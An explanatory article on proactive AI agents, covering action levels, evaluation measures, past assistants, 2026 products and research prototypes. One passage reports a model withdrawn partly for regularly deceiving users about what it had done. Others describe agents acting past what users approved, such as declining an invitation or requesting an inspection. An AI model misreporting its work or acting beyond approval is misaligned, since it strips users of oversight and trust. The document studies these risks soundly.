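# Proactive AI agents: how well they anticipate what people need, and the harm of unwanted help

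## What is a proactive AI agent?

A proactive AI agent is an AI system that starts helping a person without an explicit request. It monitors the person's messages, calendar, screen or surroundings, infers what they need, and then either offers help or acts without asking. A reactive assistant, like most chatbots so far, waits for a question or an instruction. Software companies have tried to build proactive helpers since the 1990s, and the best-known early attempt was widely mocked. As of 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have built their agents on a newer technology, large language models. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, and they can also operate other software.

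### A moved flight

Suppose a parent is due to fly home from a work trip on Thursday, landing at 3 p.m. Her daughter's school concert starts at 6 that evening. On Tuesday, the airline emails her that the flight will now land at 6:40.

A reactive assistant does nothing until she asks. If she asks when her flight lands, the assistant looks it up and answers 6:40. If she asks whether she can still get to the concert, it compares the two times and tells her no. The assistant may well be able to fix the problem, but she has to discover it herself, and the airline's email may sit unread under forty others until Wednesday night.

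A proactive agent with access to her mailbox and calendar can start work on Tuesday. Its action level is how far it goes. At the lowest level, *observe*, the agent reads the email, compares the new arrival time with her calendar and keeps checking the flight, without telling her anything. At the next level, *notify*, it tells her that the flight now lands forty minutes after the concert begins. At the *prepare* level, it also finds a flight that lands at 2:15, checks the airline's rules on free changes and fills in the form for her to approve. At the *execute* level, it rebooks her, pays whatever is due and reschedules the taxi.

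Each step up saves her more work if the agent has understood the situation, and causes her more trouble if it has not. Suppose she did see the email, and agreed with her husband by phone that he would go to the concert while she used the extra hours for one more client meeting. The agent had no access to the call. A notification would take her a glance to read, and a rebooking that waits for her approval would take perhaps a minute. If the agent has already made the change, she has lost her seat on the flight she wanted, possibly paid a fee, and has to spend the evening reversing it.

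Four terms help describe such cases. The *context stream* is the continuous flow of signals that an agent observes, such as messages, calendar entries, screen contents, location, sound and video. *Anticipation* means inferring from that stream what a person needs now or will need next. An *intervention* is anything the agent does that reaches the user or changes the world, from sending a reminder to making a purchase. Holding a seat in her name counts as an intervention, but a draft saved in a folder doesn't count until she sees it. *Restraint* means staying silent and changing nothing. If the agent had found a text message in which the husband promised to film the concert, restraint would have been the right response, though she would never have known that the agent had held back.

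An alarm clock goes off without a fresh request, but it isn't proactive, because its owner chose the time and the clock doesn't guess at a need. Standing assignments are harder to classify. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of telling an agent to watch an internet bill so that it can flag a price rise and look for a better deal. The user asked once, but the agent decides when something has happened that deserves a message and whether to send one, and those are the decisions that go wrong. It therefore makes sense to count such cases as proactive. Most of what current products do is of this kind or close to it.

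### Four possible outcomes

At any moment, an agent either steps in or stays silent, and the person either has a need she would like help with or does not, which gives four outcomes. Suppose someone reviews a week of the parent's life and picks out 100 moments when the agent might have stepped in. At 20 of them, she needed help and would have welcomed it. The agent stepped in 25 times.

| | Help needed and welcome | Help not needed or not wanted |
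|---|---|---|
| Agent steps in | Warranted help: 15 | False alarm: 10 |
| Agent stays silent | Missed need: 5 | Right silence: 70 |

*Precision* is the share of interventions that were warranted, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of real needs that the agent caught, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. When precision is low, the parent feels nagged. Low recall is harder for her to notice because a missed need often looks like bad luck, as when she arrives late at the concert and blames the airline.

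Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. An agent that speaks up at all 100 moments has a recall of 100% but a precision of 20%. Counting how often the agent made the right choice does not help either. The agent in this example did so 85 times out of 100, but a switched-off agent would have been right 80 times. Most moments involve no need, so silence is usually correct, and a measure that rewards every correct silence barely distinguishes a useful agent from no agent.

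The table also counts all interventions equally, even though some go further than others. The agent may be right that the parent would want to know about her flight but wrong to rebook it. Stepping in too early, or going further than the situation or the user's permission supports, is *over-intervention*. An agent whose notifications have excellent precision can still over-intervene when it executes actions.

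### The paperclip and the cards

In 1993 Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project to infer what software users needed from their behaviour. Their prototype tracked actions in the spreadsheet program Excel, such as opening and closing menus without choosing anything, pausing, and searching with the mouse. A Bayesian network, a model that revises the probability of each possible need as evidence arrives, used these actions to keep estimating what the user was trying to do and whether they were stuck. The design also included a lasting profile of the user's skills and a rule that weighed the expected benefit of stepping in against the disruption it would cause.

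Microsoft carried only part of this into the Office Assistant, which it shipped with Office 97. Most people remember the Assistant as Clippy, the animated paperclip that was its default character. It used Bayesian methods mainly to interpret the questions people typed, and fairly simple rules to decide when to appear uninvited. It kept no lasting profile of the user's competence, looked at a few recent actions instead of patterns over time, and didn't calculate whether an interruption was worth making.

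In its most famous intervention, the paperclip appeared when someone typed an address followed by "Dear", noted that they seemed to be writing a letter, and asked whether they would like help. The program was usually right about what the person was doing, but much less reliable at judging whether they needed help. Without a record of the user's skill, it could not tell a secretary who had written thousands of letters from someone attempting a first one. Beginners got some use out of it, at a time when many people were new to computers, but a great many others found it intrusive and complained that it interrupted them with advice that did not fit what they were doing.

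Alan Cooper, a software designer, blamed the paperclip's face rather than poor inference. The researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves had shown that people respond to computers socially, and Microsoft concluded that a computer should have a face. Cooper called this a misunderstanding. He argued that people already had a relationship with the computer and that the face intruded on it. A better model of the user would have fixed the paperclip if poor inference was the problem, but on Cooper's account even a well-informed paperclip would have annoyed people. Microsoft never tested this on the public. It turned the assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, built much of the advertising around its removal, and dropped it entirely from Office 2007.

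Google took a quieter approach with Google Now, which arrived on Android phones in July 2012. It detected repeated behaviour, including frequent locations, recurring appointments and search habits, and displayed "cards" with information the user might want next, such as traffic on the way home, the next appointment or where the car was parked. Within months it also drew on Gmail for details of flights, parcels, hotels and restaurant bookings. Critics liked it much better than the paperclip. *Popular Science* named it the innovation of the year, though some commentators remarked that the cards revealed how much Google knew about people's routines.

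Part of the difference was that users could usually ignore a card, so a useless one did little harm. Google Now also did less. It had a fixed list of card types, each for one sort of event, and it mostly informed people rather than acting for them. It could have shown the parent with the moved flight a flight card and an appointment card, but she would have had to connect the two herself. Google began phasing out the name in 2015, but the cards remained in a feed inside the Google app.

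Language models removed the need for a fixed list. A model that can read an airline's email and a school newsletter can connect them even if no programmer foresaw that combination, and a model that can operate a browser can then act on the connection. An early product of this kind from a large AI company was ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released in preview to Pro subscribers in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes it as doing research on its own initiative and delivering personalised updates based on past chats, the user's feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. OpenAI argued that a chatbot that only answers is limited by what people know to ask for. Pulse stopped at the level of notifying, and its updates appeared as cards, much like Google's.

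Early coverage of Pulse raised two doubts. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* accepted that language models would eventually do more than answer questions, but questioned how often people want one to contact them unprompted. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) pointed out that a ChatGPT that takes the initiative could become more helpful, but could also encourage people to hand over more of their private data. An agent can infer fewer needs when it has less information, so its maker always has a reason to ask for more access.

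### The agents of autumn 2026

A year later, the main products had moved from notifying users to preparing and carrying out tasks. Most of the coverage was about Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet, and Instinct, from a start-up of the same generation. In *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, Fried (2026) judged that Apple's revamped Siri was not really at the agent stage yet.

Muse was the first of the three large companies' agents to be released, and it reached the widest public. Meta had released it to a user base of several billion by late September 2026, and according to Fried the app topped the download charts in its early days. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the journalist Casey Newton, explains that Muse is free and that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. This would give Meta a financial incentive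 to have Muse suggest purchases.

DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*, an October 2026 Chinese comparison of Duet and Meta's Muse, describes Muse as a kind of household manager that shops, books tickets and fills in forms. Roughly every thirty minutes, it checks the user's email and documents without being told to. Meta has the agent ask before taking risky actions. It has also added a guard agent called Sentinel, a password vault and a command that makes Muse forget things. On 29 September, Meta also began connecting Muse to tools that small businesses use, so a shop owner's context stream may now include information from the business.

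Instinct, the least documented of the four, is a personal agent that people talk to by messaging. Newton writes that it captivated Silicon Valley in the weeks before OpenAI's launch.

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT that runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, and defines what it can do on its own. At first, dots were available only to adults on the more expensive plans, and not on personal accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and extended them to those European countries. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treated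 the expansion as a step in the rivalry with Meta, and OpenAI said improved efficiency had made it possible.

A dot observes what the user connects to it. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it also begins with the memory that ChatGPT has built up from earlier conversations. Since 28 October, some American users have been able to exchange text messages with their dot, which also texts them unprompted with updates that may be relevant. It cannot read their other text conversations, so in the flight case it would not see the husband's promise to film the concert if he sent it by text.

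OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots will "find ways to help before you ask." In one example, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot notices the new price without having been told to watch for it, checks whether the shop matches its own discounts, and starts a refund request once the user approves. It observes and prepares on its own, but waits for approval before involving another party. In another example, the dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. Purchases also need a person's approval, which subscribers in the United States can give through ChatGPT Wallet, Keverenge reports. Users can change which actions need their consent, within limits that OpenAI sets.

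These are a company's descriptions of what its product should do. Newton's limited testing gives some idea of what one dot did. It turned down a radio show's invitation because it clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped with an insurance form by finding the lease and looking through city websites. Newton was impressed. The refusal to the radio show is the most telling example because it was an execute-level action towards somebody outside the household, and it relied on the assumption that a scheduling conflict was reason enough to decline, when people sometimes move an appointment for a radio interview.

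Such an agent also needs to report its work honestly, because the user did not see it being done. The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what its users and makers intend.

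Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, which Schoon (2026) presented as a rival to both in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent answer to Muse*. It is a research preview with a waiting list, for US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans, and runs on Claude Opus 5.5. Its customers are mainly people with too much work. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* lists mail, calendars, payment services and accounting software among more than 6,000 possible connections. Duet sends a briefing every morning, drafts next steps and then, in Anthropic's words, "goes quiet until something needs you". This is the most explicit promise of restraint among these products.

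Duet checks the connected apps only every few hours, according to DoNews, because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. The price of computing therefore helps determine how often an agent checks for changes. If a flight is rescheduled two days in advance, it doesn't matter whether the agent checks every thirty minutes or every few hours. But if the gate changes shortly before boarding, an agent on Duet's schedule would probably find out after the plane had left, and would miss the need however good the model's judgement was.

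Duet also has more detailed rules than Muse about when to act alone and when to ask. It may read, draft and prepare without permission. Before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes anything, it shows the user the complete action and waits. Health and financial information needs explicit authorisation before it passes through Anthropic's cloud servers, and Duet refuses access to credit card numbers and identity documents. It will not perform some acts, such as trading securities, even with the user's consent.

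Anthropic's own demonstration shows how such a boundary can be unclear. In it, Duet helps the owner of a café chain who is about to open a new branch. Duet fills in the county's health permit form and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. After the owner approves and Duet pays, it mentions that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. The conversation shows the owner approving the payment but not the inspection request, though the owner may have agreed to it earlier or the form may have included it. Most owners would be glad of the initiative, but an owner might have preferred to pick the date, since Duet also says the espresso machine isn't due until 10 November.

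## How does an agent infer a need from a stream of signals?

A proactive agent has to infer what a person wants from camera frames, sounds, taps and messages, none of which states a need. Most systems follow roughly the same five steps. They collect signals, condense them into a description, retrieve stored information about the person, propose a need, and pass the proposal on. Each step discards much of its input, and later steps can seldom recover it. An agent can therefore reason sensibly about a need and still get it wrong because the original picture was blurred.

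Suppose a man walks home from work wearing glasses with a camera. He passes a bus stop, but he'd rather walk. In a supermarket he picks up toothpaste. In an electronics shop he stops in front of $180 headphones and wonders whether they are cheaper online. He would welcome a price comparison for the headphones, but bus times or a price comparison for the toothpaste would be false alarms.

Four research systems show how an agent might tell these moments apart. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses video and sound from wearable devices. Its successor, *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), comes from much the same team and runs on camera glasses that work with a phone. The other two systems monitor screens. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds up a picture of a person from what they do on a computer.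 Horvitz also began the Lumière project. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is designed to predict what people will do next on their phones.

### What the sensors catch

An agent can record motion, location and sound all day with little power or computing. Video quickly drains the small battery in a pair of glasses and takes a lot of computing to interpret, but it is also the most important signal for the agent to keep. ProAgent tested its system on recordings of everyday life and found that it caught a much smaller share of the real needs when video was sampled less often. Sampling less often did little harm while the wearers stayed still, but it made the system miss important events when they were moving.

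ProAgent therefore leaves its low-power sensors on and varies how often the camera takes a picture. The default is every 60 seconds, rising to every five seconds if the wearer starts moving or comes near a shop, station, restaurant or museum. A model uses each picture to predict whether the wearer needs help. If it predicts a need, the fast rate continues, and if not, the camera can slow down again. Walking would otherwise keep triggering the fast rate, so the system ignores a repeated cue for 20 seconds.

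The model's control of the camera mattered far more than the lightweight triggers. Removing that control lowered the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 21.2%, while removing the triggers lowered it by 3.1%. However, the method is slightly circular, because the camera takes pictures most often when the model has already found signs of a need. If the man in the shop stands at the headphones for forty seconds, the camera takes about eight pictures. If he sits on a park bench and a friend shows him a broken strap on her bag, the camera may take one picture or none, so the agent may miss the need.

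Speed is less of a problem. ProAgent took about 4.5 seconds to reason about a moment, while participants in Yang and colleagues' study marked periods averaging 2.8 minutes in which they would have accepted each piece of help. Picture quality caused more trouble, because movement blurred the frame and other people or objects blocked the view, which led to false alarms and missed needs. Power also remains an obstacle. ProAgent raised the glasses' hourly battery consumption by only 12.1% over idling, but the team still needed external battery packs for long recordings.

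Software that watches a screen has none of these difficulties. The system that Shaikh and colleagues built takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks, and the text is always clear. But it misses everything that happens away from the screen, such as the phone call between the parent whose flight was moved and her husband. One participant, whose user model was built from email alone, objected: "The emails I get on this account are not representative of my life."

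This system also deliberately discards some signals. Before the system stores anything, a language model checks what kind of information it is, whom it concerns, and whether this user would expect the system to have it. This check should filter out a banking password, for example. Participants still flagged seven of the 180 stored statements they reviewed as violating their privacy.

### Turning signals into sentences

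ContextAgent turns video into text before it reasons. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as words, describes what the wearer can see. Its instructions call for one or two concise sentences about what is directly observable, without guesses about the wearer's intentions. A speech recogniser transcribes what people say, and the system adds notifications from the phone.

For the man in the shop, the result might be "The user is in an electronics store, looking at a shelf of headphones." This is accurate, but it leaves out the price and that he put one pair back and picked it up again, which would both help distinguish a possible buyer from someone killing time. The next model receives only this sentence, so it can't detect what is missing.

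Yang and colleagues found the same problem when a model described a person at a gym. Its ordinary description was of the user tying a shoe while sitting on the floor. When the instructions included five examples of useful descriptions, the model also mentioned the gym and its equipment, which can help an agent infer what the user needs. Using only ordinary descriptions lowered ContextAgent's accuracy by two to five percentage points, depending on the language model. Their ProAgent avoids part of this loss by giving the image itself to the model that makes the decision, so details missing from the description can still affect the decision.

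On a phone, researchers can measure the loss more precisely. The Act2Intention system looks at the screen before and after each tap and describes the app, the action and its apparent purpose in at most 20 words. It then groups related descriptions into stretches and gives each stretch an intention, such as ordering an iced coffee without ice through a delivery app. In the main test of this step, the system received reference descriptions of the taps, and a version of the model Qwen2.5-7B that had been fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) found every boundary between intentions. It was much less successful at wording the intentions, scoring 0.49 against what the phone users had written, on a scale where 1 means an identical meaning.

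Yan and colleagues examined 100 sequences with correct boundaries to find out why. Most of the low scores came from descriptions that were too general or lacked details. Proactive help depends on those details. An agent that has recorded only "order a drink" has a fair chance of offering to reorder the wrong one. The score fell further, to 0.45 at best, with descriptions that a vision-language model wrote from the screenshots.

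Agents need to summarise the raw record before reasoning from it. Act2Intention tested how well models predict a user's next intention from summarised intentions and from the list of individual actions. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B named the right category 50% of the time with the summarised intentions but only 8.5% with the individual actions, and GPT-4o fell from 34.5% to 12%. The lists of actions were very long, which obscured the user's purpose. Summarising is still difficult because nobody can say in advance which detail will matter.

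### Statements about a person

An agent can rarely tell from a description of the current situation alone whether someone wants help. Two people in front of the same shelf may want different things, so the agent also uses its user model. In ContextAgent and ProAgent, this model is largely a *persona*, a set of short statements about someone's identity, habits and preferences, such as being price-sensitive or preferring the metro.

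The general user model of Shaikh and colleagues generates such statements itself from what it observes, and assigns a confidence to each. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system stores the statement that the user has an invitation to a wedding, with a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is visible. It may also store the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4 because nothing on the screen mentions a suit and the user may already own one. Each statement is stored with an explanation, a link to the observations that support it, and a rating of how quickly it will go out of date. A statement that the user is a doctoral student stays true for years, while one that the user is fixing a particular software bug may be out of date by the evening.

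When a new statement arrives, the system searches for related older ones, giving more weight to recent ones. A language model sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated statements. If the new statement confirms or contradicts an old one, the model combines the two into a revised statement with a new confidence rating. In one example, the system had recorded, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then observed him sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and rated its confidence in that statement 6 as well. The model revised these into the statement that ice cream recipes *regularly* distract him, with a confidence of 10.

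In that example, revision turned two events into a habit, and anyone who reads only the final statement cannot tell how little evidence supports it. The system's confidence was usually too low, though. Eighteen people, mostly from a university, tested the system by supplying their last 200 emails each and judging a sample of the resulting statements. With the model Llama 3.3 70B, 76% of the statements were correct on average, and participants accepted every statement that had the highest confidence.

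Retrieval and revision did not make the statements noticeably more accurate. A version without either was correct 74% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the full system. Retrieval did make the system's stated confidence more reliable, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a system that always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, while a version that revised its statements without searching for related ones scored 0.36, worse than always claiming 50%. This is probably the study's most useful finding, because an agent uses these confidence levels when it considers what to do.

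A correct inference is not necessarily useful, however. The system correctly concluded that one participant found notifications from the website Academia.edu annoying, which may not call for any help. The system can also be confident in an inference drawn from bad evidence. It mistook the content of a phishing email for another participant's own interest, and stored it with a confidence rating the participant called "decently high". Someone who can email a person can therefore influence what the agent infers about them, even if the person never replies.

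An agent with a large store of statements has to pick the few that apply. In ProAgent's tests, accuracy dropped as the number of irrelevant statements grew, so ProAgent files its statements by type of scene, such as shopping or travel. A small, fast program lists the objects in the camera image, compares the list with stored examples, and picks the most likely scene. The agent then reads only the statements filed under that scene. This made the text that the model had to read 6.5 times shorter and raised accuracy by up to 13.9%. But if the program picks the wrong scene, the agent reads the wrong statements. For example, if it takes an electronics shop inside a railway station for a travel scene, the man's shopping preferences never reach the model.

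### From a situation to a need

The next model in the chain receives a description and some facts about the person, and must infer whether the person needs help. ContextAgent trained small language models to do this. Annotators first wrote 200 everyday situations, covering what a person would see and hear, any phone notifications, and a persona where relevant. They scored each situation from 1 (no help is called for) to 5 (help is strongly called for) and listed the tools an agent should use, such as a bus timetable or a weather service. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then generated many more in the same style, which annotators checked. The benchmark has 1,000 situations of nine kinds, from work to casual conversation.

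The team also had an advanced model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out the reasoning that leads from a situation to the right decision. They then fine-tuned the smaller models to produce the reasoning first, the score second and the tools last. If someone reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, such a model should reason that the person is probably stranded, give a high score, and call up the timetable and perhaps a taxi service. ContextAgent steps in when the score is 3 or more. Removing the written reasoning from the training data lowered accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B slightly, from 89.4% to 85.7%.

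Taking away the persona, in training as well as in testing, did more damage.

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy with / without persona | Missed detections with / without | False detections with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% / 77.5% | 1.3% / 7.8% | 9.1% / 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 87.4% / 80.6% | 3.0% / 8.1% | 9.5% / 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.8% / 79.9% | 2.7% / 9.2% | 8.5% / 10.9% |

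Missed and false detections are the same as missed needs and false alarms, respectively. The two rates and the accuracy add up to about 100%, so each is evidently a share of *all* situations in the test. The 9.1% in the first row is therefore not the share of interventions that were unwarranted.

The persona reduced both errors in all three models, especially missed detections. This makes sense because a persona can reveal a need that the scene doesn't show. For example, a menu doesn't show that the diner is watching what he eats, but his persona can. The effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning. GPT-4o, which received only ten worked examples, went from 81.6% to 92.1% with personas.

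But the experiment probably overstates how much a persona helps in practice. In this benchmark, annotators or language models wrote the persona together with the situation and the correct answer, and the language models were told to include traits that would influence how the person responds to proactive help. Such a persona is nearly always relevant and sometimes a strong hint to the correct answer. A user model built from months of observation contains hundreds of statements, most of them irrelevant and perhaps a quarter of them wrong.

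The test also contained far more needs than ordinary life. One of the weaker systems missed a need in 41% of the situations, so at least 41% contained one. No help was needed in at most 59%, and ContextAgent's false detections, which were 9.1% of all situations, made up at least 15% of those. If the man with the glasses needs help at only 5 moments in 100, then at the same rate an agent with an accuracy near 90% on the benchmark would interrupt him without reason about 14 times for every 5 times it helped.

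All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and size made a difference even among them. Qwen2.5-72B reached 93.5% with examples, personas and written reasoning but no fine-tuning, ahead of every small model the team had trained. Newer models should reason better still, but they cannot take into account a price tag that the description left out.

### Why a bus stop in view proves little

In the ProAgent study, the false alarms that people found most irritating came when an agent detected an object that can accompany a need and treated it as a sign that the need was present. Systems compared with ProAgent offered help when they detected a product, a menu or a transit sign. Some reacted to subway advertisements while the participant was absorbed in his or her phone.

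Suppose the man passes 40 bus stops in a week and wants a bus at two of them. An agent that offers bus times whenever it detects a stop will be right twice and wrong 38 times. The sight of a stop is weak evidence because it occurs just as reliably when he doesn't want a bus. Useful evidence occurs more often when he does. Say he stands still beside a stop four times that week, twice to wait for a bus and twice to answer a message. An agent that offered bus times only when he stood still would be right half the time.

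Even then, it would have established only that he wants a bus. He may take the 5:40 every Thursday and not need a timetable. The Office paperclip made the same mistake when it detected that someone was writing a letter and assumed they wanted help. To infer a need, an agent has to work out what a person is doing and then what they lack, and a visible cue is usually evidence only of the first.

ProAgent tries to separate a passing glance from real interest by checking how steady the view is. It looks for distinctive points, such as corners and edges, that appear in both of two consecutive camera frames. If enough of them match, the wearer has probably kept looking at the same thing. If few match, he was probably walking past or turning his head, so the agent drops the suggestion. A second check drops suggestions that closely resemble recent ones. When Yang and colleagues removed both checks,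 false detections rose by 5.3% and the number of messages nearly doubled. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, hardly changed, so a system could send people twice as many unwanted messages without a noticeably worse score.

Steady looking is better evidence of a need than presence alone, but it isn't a request for help. The man may well study the toothpaste for half a minute because he is comparing ingredients. In one false detection, ProAgent offered price comparisons to a participant who was browsing products. The participant liked such comparisons only for expensive things like electronics, not for cheap everyday goods, a preference no camera could have shown.

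### Predicting the next move on a phone

A phone provides richer signals than a street scene because the user chooses every tap. Act2Intention has the most data of the four projects, with 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions in 52 apps. Only 13,149 of the intentions are real, collected from 90 people who recorded their phone use in March and April 2024. Each time they switched apps, the recorder prompted them to note what they were about to do. Language models generated the rest for training, but Yan and colleagues tested their system only on the real ones.

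The system receives a person's 50 most recent intentions and the time of day, and predicts the next intention. In the main comparison, the best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, predicted the right category 54.2% of the time out of about 120 categories, which is far better than chance. The best model without fine-tuning, Qwen-max, managed 48.5%. Predictions of the actual intention were much rougher, with a best similarity score of 0.42 out of 1. An agent might correctly predict that someone will shop on their phone without knowing what they want to buy.

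In Act2Intention, adding a persona raised the category accuracy of a fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B only slightly, from 53.1% to 55.5%, a much smaller gain than in ContextAgent. This is probably because Act2Intention's personas summarise the same person's earlier phone use, much of which the model could already read, whereas ContextAgent's personas contained information that appeared nowhere else. The best model's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 43.6% for people whose data was not used in training. New users should therefore expect lower accuracy than the headline figure, at least until the agent has adapted to them.

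Act2Intention also shows how errors accumulate from one step to the next. Its system interpreted a person's past actions, predicted their next intention, and then carried it out on a simulated phone. It completed the right task 22.7% of the time. When given the person's true intention instead of a prediction, the same software succeeded 47.6% of the time. Wrong predictions therefore lost roughly half of the successes that were possible with the true intention, and the remaining failures came from errors in operating the apps. The models that operated the phone were small, and newer ones would no doubt complete more tasks. But when the prediction is wrong, better operation only makes the agent more likely to complete the wrong task.

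This project predicts a person's next intention, but people don't always need help with what they are already about to do. If the man opens his messages every evening at seven, a system can predict it perfectly, and he still won't want help opening them. He may need help renewing his passport precisely because he has no intention of doing it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their data do not show when an interruption would be welcome and that they have not yet asked users whether the suggestions are any good. Their system prepares its prediction while the phone is asleep and shows it when the screen comes on, regardless of why the user picked up the phone.

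### Passing the proposal on

The inference stage produces a proposal, ideally with an indication of how sure the agent is. Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, generates five suggestions for every new statement about the user. For the wedding, it combined the statements that he was probably going (0.8) and that he owned nothing suitable to wear (0.6), and proposed looking for a cheap suit to rent. The suggestion is useful only if both statements are true. If they were independent, the chance of that would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Most needs rest on several assumptions, so a proposal can be unreliable even when each assumption looks reasonable.

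Gumbo then weighs the likely benefit of interrupting against the disruption, and does any preparatory work that it can undo. For example, it looks for shops that rent suits but doesn't order a suit. Five people used it for five days, and on the first day it only observed. They found several of its suggestions useful, and two asked to keep it. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because there were only five participants and they were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances.

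For the ProAgent study, twenty volunteers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of their lives in five cities, using a camera on their glasses or chest and a phone that captured sound, movement and location. They then watched their recordings and marked when they would have wanted help, and with what. Measured against these marks, ProAgent, running on a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, had up to 27.7% higher accuracy than the competing systems, up to 20.5% fewer false detections and up to 9.2% fewer missed ones. Each figure is the largest gap, so the lead over the strongest competitor was smaller.

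The same 20 people rated the help itself. More than 85% considered the timing appropriate, 75% found the content useful, and 75% did not find it intrusive, with the rest neutral on intrusiveness. They liked concrete information, such as when the next train would arrive, and disliked messages that only asked whether they needed help. 85% were willing to use ProAgent in daily life. These are good results for a prototype, but 90% of the participants had never used a proactive assistant, and they were judging help for situations the equipment had captured rather than months of interruptions from the device.

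Their answers also suggest that the marks missed some needs. Some participants had not marked a need for a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time, but found the reminder acceptable once they saw it. ProAgent's count of false alarms therefore includes some help that people would have welcomed. People don't always recognise a need until somebody points it out, which is one of the better arguments for proactive agents but also makes them harder to evaluate.

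When the agent gets it wrong, the user's reaction can correct the stored preferences. If the man with the glasses says that he doesn't care about the bus, ProAgent saves his comment together with the help it gave and the circumstances, including the time and place. A language model then looks for a pattern in these records. In the team's example, it concluded that, at bus stops near a certain location, the user "does not want bus schedule notifications when they are just passing by." The system merges the new preference with similar old ones and replaces any that conflict with it. The next time he walks past, the agent retrieves the preference and should stay silent. Preferences learned this way reduced ProAgent's false detections by 5.8% and raised its F1 score by 5.1%.

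The gain is modest, perhaps because a remark like this is hard to generalise correctly. If the agent applies it to only one location, the man will have to complain again at the next stop. If the agent applies it to every stop, it will stay quiet on an evening when he has twisted his ankle and would welcome a bus. The right preference is to stay quiet when he is "just passing by", but the agent must still work out whether he is passing or waiting, which it got wrong the first time.

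## How does an agent decide whether to step in?

Once an agent has inferred what a person might need, it has a proposal and, at best, a probability that the person wants it. It must then choose between acting, asking and staying silent. The usual way to choose predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares the expected value of each option, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are.

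His test case was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email software, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether they wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

### Why there are two thresholds

Suppose a friend writes "Lunch on Thursday?" The user either wants a calendar appointment or doesn't, so each of the three options has two possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values here are invented for illustration.

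| | Appointment wanted | Appointment not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, creating it has an expected value of p. Asking is always worth 0.8, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0.2 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p), or 1 − 0.8p. Doing nothing is therefore best when p is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 80%, and creating the appointment is best above 80%.

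The threshold for acting is higher than the threshold for asking because a wrong action does more harm than an unnecessary question. When the guess is right, asking is only slightly less useful than acting. If LookOut could not ask, it would have a single threshold of about 56%, and would create appointments based on guesses only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the screen has room for it. Staying silent does more harm when the user is in a hurry. Suppose the value of an unwanted question drops to 0.5 because the user is busy, and the other values stay the same. The threshold for asking rises from 25% to 45%, but the threshold for acting falls from 80% to 71%. An agent designed to ask fewer unwanted questions will therefore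 stay silent more often, but also act without asking more often, unless its designer also increases the penalty for wrong actions.

In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend the scheme to four options by adding "assist", offering a draft or suggestion that the person can reject. They also conclude that, apart from any effect on politeness or the relationship, a question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or does next. If the agent will keep checking the moved flight anyway, the parent gains nothing from being asked whether it should.

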